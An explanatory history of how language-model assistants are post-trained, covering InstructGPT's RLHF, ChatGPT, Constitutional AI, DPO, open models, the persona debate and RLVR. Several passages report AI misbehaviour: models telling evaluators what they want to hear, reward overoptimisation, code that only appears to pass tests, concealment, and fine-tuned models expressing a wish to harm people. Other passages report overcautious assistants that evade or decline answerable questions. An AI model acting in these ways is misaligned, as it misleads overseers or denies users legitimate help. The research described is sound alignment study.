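OpenAI found its roughly 40 labellers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates by testing how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and how well they answered sensitive requests. It also asked candidates which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge.

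The three steps used different prompts:

| Step | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers wrote almost 90% of the prompts for the demonstrations. Many of these overlapped, because the researchers often made several training prompts out of one instruction and its worked examples. Customers wrote most of the prompts in the second step and all of them in the third.

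The customers' prompts came from the Playground, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts and took at most about 200 prompts from any one organisation. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

### From rankings to rewards

A labeller who ranks K responses supplies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons with the same kind of loss as in the 2017 experiments. They averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than one with four.

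At first the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together. Each response then appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted: it learned the training comparisons too closely to predict new ones well. Processing all the pairs from a prompt at once solved the problem. It also took less computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy it scored had 175 billion. Training a larger reward model was less stable, and using one would have made reinforcement learning take much more compute, though it might have predicted labellers' choices better.

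During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 256,000 responses to the roughly 31,000 prompts. Training tried to maximise

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The terms are:

- **r(x, y)** is the reward model's score for the policy's response y to a customer's prompt x. The researchers shifted the scores so that labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.
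- **β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))** is the KL penalty, where π is the policy and ρ is the supervised fine-tuned model. The researchers set β to 0.02.
- **log π(z)** is the log of the probability that the policy gives to a passage z from GPT-3's pre-training data. This is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed, so raising it keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Its weight, γ, was 27.8.

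With β at 0.02, the KL penalty is light. A response that the policy is ten times more likely to write than the fine-tuned model is loses only about 0.046 points of reward. Even so, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained without the penalty (β at 0), and also to models trained with β at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO-ptx when it includes the pre-training term, and PPO when γ, the coefficient on that term, is zero. "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models.

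### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred its responses 85% of the time.

GPT-3 does better with a carefully written prompt, so the researchers also tested it with introductory text meant to make it follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for such text, and they used the version that the reward model scored highest. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The test prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an early InstructGPT, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

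The researchers also tested whether the models had learned only the preferences of the labellers who produced their training data. They hired a second group of labellers, who had contributed none of that data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. In another test, they trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original labellers. These models predicted the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. Both results suggest that other people share these preferences, at least those hired through the same two companies.

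### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarising an article, require the model to use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its responses to these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The evidence on general knowledge is less clear. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues say InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, yet elsewhere they call the improvement small but significant. Automatic scoring showed a larger jump for the biggest model, from 25% to 69%, but according to the paper's acknowledgements, two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that such scores overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

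InstructGPT also made mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, possibly because its training data had too few prompts with false premises. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspected that it answered this way because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

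To measure toxicity, they had the models continue the beginnings of sentences, some of them offensive, and scored the results with an automatic tool. These are the average scores for the largest models, where a higher number means more toxic text:

| Instruction given to the model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
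| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful, and it was much more toxic when instructed to be offensive. The training had made the model better at following both kinds of instruction. Labellers also rated it less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction, but saw little difference without one.

The bias tests used pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. A model without bias would give both sentences the same probability. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 by this measure, and became more biased when the researchers told it to be respectful. They thought the model might have become more certain of its choices, whether or not those choices matched a stereotype.

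### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is any loss of ability or added cost that comes from training a model to behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues found one when they trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning but without the pre-training term. These results are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt, and higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
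|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and reasoning with numbers (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts alone lowered all four scores. To reduce the drop, the researchers combined every update towards a higher reward with an update towards better prediction of GPT-3's original training text, using eight examples of that text for each response the policy wrote. This removed the drop on two of the tests and much of it on the other two, without changing labellers' preferences much.

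They also tried a simpler remedy with their smallest model by increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Even at a hundred times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. It therefore could not replace training on more of the original text.

Mixing in pre-training text did not entirely remove the loss in performance. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 15.8, so training on demonstrations can also lower scores. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that the pre-training text could bring back some of the behaviour they were trying to remove.

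In August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported another drawback in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*: some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the pre-trained models. The three had not realised this from public benchmarks.

### A small addition to the bill

For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.8% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. According to the August statement, the human feedback took about 20,000 hours. If 40 people had supplied all of it, each would have worked 500 hours, or about three months full-time.

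Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. The 1.3-billion-parameter result supports this, but that model was also pre-trained, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning can replace pre-training. The argument would also appeal to a company with no interest in safety, since it could offer customers a better model at a fraction of the price.

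### The aims in the paper

Ouyang and colleagues call next-token prediction "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. They weren't claiming that GPT-3 had hostile goals.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, places the model in the same research programme as the 2017 experiments and the work on summaries. The programme aims to find methods that will also work for future AI systems by improving the alignment of existing models and learning from what goes wrong. The paper acknowledges that this does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but argues that it gives researchers evidence about what works and that RLHF is a component of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

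OpenAI also had a safety reason to care about performance. If alignment makes a model worse at tasks people care about (an "alignment tax"), developers may choose an unaligned model instead, and future developers could do the same with far more capable systems. On this reasoning, making InstructGPT useful was part of the safety work, so evidence that OpenAI wanted a useful model doesn't show whether it also wanted a safe one.

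Companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues say that companies usually do this to get good performance on their own use case, while the aim of their work was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. OpenAI had been offering InstructGPT to customers for a year by then, so it had a reason to describe the work favourably. But the stated aims match those in the earlier papers on language and human feedback, and nobody yet knew how successful ChatGPT would be.

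In January 2022, OpenAI publicly presented the training both as progress on alignment and as a way to make its product more convenient. It told customers that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and it described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts.

In the August statement, Leike, Schulman and Wu called RLHF their main technique for aligning deployed models. They did not expect it to be enough for AGI, because people would struggle to judge the work of more capable systems, and a model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. They still thought RLHF worth perfecting because the proposals they were most excited about would build on it. They also valued the API for research, since it showed how the methods performed on a wide range of tasks that customers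 were willing to pay for.

### Helpfulness first

While collecting the training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order and wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

They gave a practical reason for the difference. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, but whether a response is harmful depends on how it is used. Someone might want toxic text to train a program that detects it, for example. A model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work and allowed the model to give harmful or dishonest responses when users asked for them. They said InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that, in most cases, it follows an instruction even if doing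 so could cause harm.

Under the guidelines for the final evaluations, labellers could still prefer a much more helpful response to one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

In training, the team therefore rewarded behavior closer to the needs of a product than the team's stated aims suggest. This is a good reason not to treat InstructGPT as a finished attempt at a harmless model. It is weaker evidence about the team's motives, because the researchers disclosed the choice and named refusals as their next step.

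### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, not with human values in general. They described several influences on the result.

The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The team paid for only one person's judgement on most comparisons, so the data usually didn't show whether others would have disagreed.

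The researchers influenced the labellers by writing their instructions and answering questions about difficult cases in a chat room. Customers determined what most of the later prompts were about. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its API customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. Customers' interests may also differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform.

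"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" described it as impossible to train one system that matched everyone's preferences, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. It added that a model chosen by one group might still affect the wider public.

### Which models used reinforcement learning

The paper describes reinforcement learning as the final step, but OpenAI did not use it for every model that it offered to customers.

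| Release | Training after pre-training |
|---|---|
| First InstructGPT, January 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| Default InstructGPT models, January 2022 | The same human feedback data as in the paper, with a "slightly different" method |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003, 2022 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning on conversations, then RLHF |

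The second row comes from a footnote to the January announcement, which promised details in a later publication. The announcement's main text presents RLHF as the core technique, so a reader could easily assume the default models were the ones tested in the paper. The information about the two text-davinci models comes from Christiano's comment under his essay. He had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Customers' satisfaction with InstructGPT in early 2022 is therefore not good evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

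### The launch of ChatGPT

In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT. The base model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. Trainers wrote the demonstrations as whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. To collect rankings, it picked chatbot messages at random from trainers' conversations with the chatbot and asked trainers to rank several alternatives to each. It then ran reinforcement learning with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

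ChatGPT improved on two of InstructGPT's weaknesses, accepting false premises and complying with inappropriate requests. In an example from the launch post, a user asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506, then described what he might have thought of the modern country. OpenAI also tried to make ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests, which the InstructGPT team had put off, and added a separate filter for some unsafe content.

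OpenAI traced some of ChatGPT's remaining problems to its training. The model was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also sometimes stated falsehoods confidently, but training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. Training it on demonstrations could also mislead it, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, and trainers write from their own knowledge.

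According to the post, OpenAI released ChatGPT to get feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. It made the system free during what it called a research preview and ran a contest for useful reports, with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It described the launch as part of "iterative deployment", in which lessons from each release inform the next. It also credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful responses.

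Several people who worked on ChatGPT gave a similar account in Will Douglas Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, March 2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the company saw ChatGPT as a research preview, a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and wanted the public's feedback to help fix its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist, said they hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. ChatGPT was famous by then, but their recollections agree with the launch post, which OpenAI wrote before anyone knew how popular the chatbot would be.

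Other reports also suggest that expectations were low. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some employees thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring. A press account that Willison (2023) quotes describes a betting pool on first-week user numbers in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The same account reports that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. That fits a low-key preview, but it is odd given that one stated purpose of the release was to learn about risks.

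Two people with knowledge of the figures told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million by January. Either figure is hundreds of times the highest bet for the first week, so OpenAI probably did not plan the November release as the mass-market product it became.

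## Why did other laboratories adopt the recipe, and what did they change?

Other laboratories adopted the recipe partly because researchers left OpenAI and continued the work elsewhere. Amodei, Kaplan and others who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic in 2021, and Irving took his interest in human feedback to DeepMind. Both laboratories were training assistants before ChatGPT came out. Most other developers followed after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted an assistant.

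### An assistant to experiment on

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed studying alignment with a general-purpose text assistant. They thought most existing work was speculative or dealt with specialised systems and sub-problems. This was excusable when no general and capable AI was available to study, but large language models had changed that. Because people can ask such an assistant anything, they can find many ways in which it fails. If researchers managed to align current models, they could test the methods on larger ones, and if they kept failing, they would have a strong argument for more caution about building and releasing larger models.

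The paper defines an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", often shortened to HHH. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it needs and suggests a better approach if the request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, doesn't overstate its abilities, and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues chose these criteria because they were simple and memorable, but acknowledged that the criteria were partly subjective and could conflict. OpenAI used the same three criteria for InstructGPT.

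Their first assistant needed no fine-tuning. Two of the researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. With this prompt in front of a user's question, the base model continued the pattern and answered as the assistant. Although the assistant never refused anything in these conversations, the prompt made larger models better at choosing the less harmful of two answers in a test the researchers had written. It lowered small models' scores on writing Python code but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

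A long prompt takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model. The researchers therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it previously did with it:

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model given the list predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but nothing in that training would lead it to begin its next text with 64. Context distillation trains the model to predict 64 first, without seeing the list. Distillation lost little, since contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

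Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to be enough, because a model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. They therefore tested whether learning from comparisons improves on imitation. Using pairs of good and bad answers, they trained one model to imitate the good answers and another to score the good answers above the bad ones with the pairwise loss from the 2017 experiments. They then tested how well each model could identify the better answer in new pairs.

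Scoring did much better than imitation when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but made little difference when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. This makes sense because someone training a model by imitation must either use only the best examples or teach it to copy mediocre ones too. The experiment measured only how well models judge text. The researchers expected better judgements to improve reinforcement learning, but they left that for their next paper.

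### Separate data for help and harm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They skipped the written demonstrations that OpenAI had used and started reinforcement learning from a context-distilled model. They updated the reward model and the policy about once a week so that crowdworkers were always talking to a recent version.

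The InstructGPT team had put helpfulness first in training and left refusals for later. Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to elicit harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful response. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

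Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is a harmful one, and the safest response to almost any question is to refuse. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to distinguish the cases, and larger ones did so more reliably. The resulting assistant was nearly as useful as one trained only to help, and much less likely to give harmful replies when provoked. But the workers who collected the harmlessness data chose the worse response at every turn, which made the conversations increasingly harmful, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

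Small models did much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt had no worked examples, and about as well when it had some. The researchers concluded that RLHF does not compromise the abilities of large models, and that there was little reason to release a model without it. Their evidence is more favourable to RLHF than OpenAI's, since GPT-3 had lost accuracy on several tests until OpenAI mixed in pre-training text.

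To test how far the rewards could be trusted, the team split its data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers also worried that their models might be aligned only on the surface. Good ratings show how a model behaves in conversations like those the crowdworkers had, but they don't reflect problems that never came up in those conversations.

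### From raters' judgement to written rules

DeepMind gave its raters more specific questions. It presented Sparrow in September 2022, starting from its Chinchilla model with a prompt describing a helpful assistant. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human. In some conversations, raters chose the best response. In others, they tried to make Sparrow break one rule and marked whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another to detect broken rules, and used both to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning.

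Researchers could see what had gone wrong from specific rules, but not from a general judgement of harm. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the prompted model it was built from. Sparrow could also search the web and show its evidence, and raters judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported 78% of the time. DeepMind did not release it to the public.

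In December 2022 Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept written rules but replaced the people who judged harm with a language model. The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, and has two parts:

1. The assistant answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. In one example, it first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, and after the criticism advises against doing so. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
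2. This model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model judges which fits a principle better. These judgements, together with people's choices about helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew at random from 16 principles, which they called a constitution. They said they made the change partly because Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged sensitive questions, as crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and they wanted one that would explain its objections instead. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of individual choices, and developers can change it without collecting new labels. The researchers also wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise AI, because people may need such help with more capable systems.

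Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the earlier one at a similar level of helpfulness. Training it for too long made it preachy and prone to stock phrases of reassurance. The process still depended on people. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles, in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way, and the AI judge had learned from human writing what words like "harmful" mean.

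### Doing without reinforcement learning

Google's LaMDA, described in January 2022, used human judgements without reinforcement learning. Its largest version started from the same base model as FLAN. Raters marked whether individual responses were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and Google fine-tuned the model both to write responses and to predict those marks. For each reply, LaMDA wrote several candidates, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe, and returned the one it scored highest among the rest. This avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but the system has to write and score extra responses for every reply. Bard, the chatbot Google released in 2023, first ran on a version of LaMDA.

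Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in May 2023, puts the preferences into the model's weights without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. That leaves a loss that uses only the probabilities that the policy, π, and the model it started from, ρ, give to the preferred answer, y₁, and the rejected one, y₂:

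loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. When training starts, π equals ρ, so the difference is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

DPO was meant to make preference training simpler and less computationally demanding. With PPO, developers have to train a reward model, keep several large networks in memory, and generate new responses throughout training. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and runs much like supervised fine-tuning. But basic DPO gets no feedback on the new responses the model becomes likely to write, and later work by Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can still over-optimise for the preferences it is trained on.

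### The open versions

Simplicity mattered most to groups with small budgets, and they could use the recipe only if someone gave them a base model. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, as both base and chat models. It also described in detail how it trained the chat models. Meta used 27,540 demonstrations and more than a million human comparisons, and it repeated the preference training over several rounds. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, much as Anthropic had separated its data.

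The Llama 2 paper explains why Meta used reinforcement learning. Many of Meta's researchers at first preferred demonstrations, which give a model more information per example, and thought reinforcement learning was unstable. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning worked well for its cost. Annotators differ in how well they write, and a model trained on their demonstrations learns from the weak ones too, but people who can't write a good answer can often still recognise one.

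Later open models kept the order of the stages but changed how they used preferences and where these came from:

| Release | Model | Method of preference training | Main source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | Fine-tuning on the best of several responses, then PPO | People |
| October 2023 | Zephyr (Hugging Face) | DPO | GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | DPO | GPT-4 |
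| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | DPO | People |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | DPO, followed by RLVR | GPT-4o |

Zephyr and both Tülu models therefore went through preference training with little new human feedback. Anthropic had used AI judgements partly as an experiment in supervision, but small teams used them mainly as a cheap substitute for human labellers.

The Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the data and code for Tülu 3 as well as the weights, because the leading companies no longer disclosed how they did this part of the training. It later applied similar stages to its OLMo models, for which it also publishes the pre-training data. Outsiders can therefore examine the whole recipe in OLMo, but not in the models that most people use.

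### Is the assistant a character?

All these versions train a model to write the AI assistant's side of a conversation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (June 2025) that this assistant is a fictional character that researchers made up for an experiment and companies then released as a product.

A base model can continue a speech by a politician because it has read many of them. In 2021 it had read almost nothing by a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, since none existed. The 14 conversations showed how the assistant talks, but very little about who it is or what it cares about. In nostalgebraist's view, the model has to fill the gap from what it has read, including science fiction and, in later models, people's descriptions of earlier chatbots. In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist wrote that developers are "creating a guy from scratch" whether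 they like it or not, and should think harder about what kind of guy. nostalgebraist praised Constitutional AI as the right basic approach, but wanted helpfulness to follow from a full character rather than from separate training.

The story of an experiment that became a product fits Anthropic fairly well. Its researchers wrote the prompt quickly, for research, and its later assistants grew out of that work. The story fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had included a friendly AI assistant in its sample prompts for GPT-3 in 2020 and had been selling an instruction-following model since January 2021. But the argument about the missing character doesn't depend on who wrote the first prompt, since InstructGPT's demonstrations also gave little information about who was speaking.

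Several replies disputed how much the gap matters. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but disagreed that writing about misaligned AI does much to bring it about. He thought such writing might slightly shift which character a base model tends to produce, but that later training would overwhelm the shift. His colleague Sam Marks objected that a well-written character won't survive training that rewards bad behaviour, such as writing code that only appears to pass its tests, so developers would still have to notice that behaviour and stop rewarding it. The writer known as janus worried instead that punishing a model for any mention of an earlier chatbot's misbehaviour could train it to conceal information it has.

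Others thought the gap was smaller than the essay suggested, or less specific to AI. Chris Leong pointed out that companies now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Richard Ngo argued that people also start with a vague idea of who they are and fill it in as they go, and Kind (2025) made a similar point in *Humans Are Voids Too*. But a person's needs and history limit which character they can adopt, and it isn't clear what limits a language model in this way.

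Eight months later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit others, including nostalgebraist, with having the idea before them. Their example of an early assistant is the prompt with 14 conversations.

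If the account is right, training a model on a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer implies malice, and the wider effect disappears. The researchers also cite work on the networks' internal activity, which found that a direction separating assistant-like characters from others already exists in base models, before any training as an assistant.

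Other evidence suggests that the character doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. The unfinished message was the user's, so post-training had changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's lines. The researchers don't think their observations settle whether a model could have goals of its own behind the character.

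They also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, which is close to what nostalgebraist had asked for. They describe Claude's constitution, which is much longer than the original 16 principles, as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could make models less like characters, though they had not noticed this during 2025. In April 2026 nostalgebraist reported a subjective impression that assistants' personas were getting less coherent.

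## Do the later stages add ability or bring out what pre-training supplied?

On the persona account, post-training selects a character that the base model could already play. Similarly, post-training may bring out abilities the base model already has, or it may teach the model to do things it couldn't do before. In January 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do. Lambert calls the general form of this view the elicitation theory of post-training.

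If the later stages only bring out abilities from pre-training, a base model should do about as well as the fully trained model when it gets a good prompt or enough attempts. A small number of training examples should also be enough to bring those abilities out. If the later stages add abilities, the fully trained model should solve problems that the base model practically never solves, and more training should increase the number of such problems.

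A base model gives almost any text some probability, however small. The best policy under a KL penalty only reweights the original model's answers, but that can turn a one-in-a-million answer into a common one. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, so researchers often ask how many attempts the base model needs to produce such an answer.

### Exams before and after RLHF

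OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the multiple-choice sections of exams such as the SAT and the bar exam to compare the base version of GPT-4 with the version trained by RLHF. The two did almost equally well on average. The 1cademy study page *Origin of GPT-4 Exam Capabilities in Pre-training* gives the scores as 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training.

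Each prompt in the test began with several solved problems and their explanations, which helped the base model by showing it what to do. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the base model would respond to a question without examples. The test also left out the essays and other written answers. OpenAI's RLHF was meant to make answers more factual and better behaved, not to raise exam scores. The result is good evidence that this training added little exam knowledge, but it can't show what reinforcement learning would do if it were used to train a model on hard problems.

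RLHF did make a large difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it was much better. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test.

RLHF also made the model's confidence less reliable. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gave a probability of 70% were right. After post-training, its calibration was much worse. Reweighting could produce this effect. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and training multiplies the weight of the first by about seven. Its probability rises to about 95%, although training has added no information about the question.

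### A thousand examples, or none

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) described fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 examples. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Lambert quotes: a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

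Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. But the improvement shows up mainly on a narrow set of tests that compare chat responses, such as AlpacaEval, and doesn't always carry over to harder tasks. He notes that Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. He also rejects the word "superficial", because different data can change what a model does as well as how it sounds.

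Unlike LIMA's fine-tuning, prompting changes none of the model's weights. Anthropic's prompt of 14 conversations made a base model act as an assistant, and well-chosen examples in the prompt made GPT-3 perform as well as copies fine-tuned on the FLAN or T0 data. These results favour elicitation, since a few pages of prompt can hardly teach a model much. But labellers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the best introductory text that OpenAI's researchers had found. That preference doesn't show whether InstructGPT has a new ability or uses an old one more reliably.

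Lambert compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams keep the same chassis all season but make the car much faster by improving everything around it. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute. For the second version, the institute changed the post-training but kept the pre-training largely the same, and the model's average score on popular tests rose from 35 to 48. The gain shows how much post-training can improve a model's scores, but not whether the base model already had the ability.

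### Rewards that a program can check

All of this early evidence comes from training on demonstrations and preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which the Tülu 3 team named in late 2024, trains the model on problems with answers that a program can check. The reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if the response y to problem x passes the check, and 0 otherwise

For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the solution on a set of tests. The model can reason at length before answering, and the reward doesn't depend on how it reasons. People don't have to judge the responses, so developers can run far more attempts. These checks also avoid the errors of a learned reward model, although they can still pass a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

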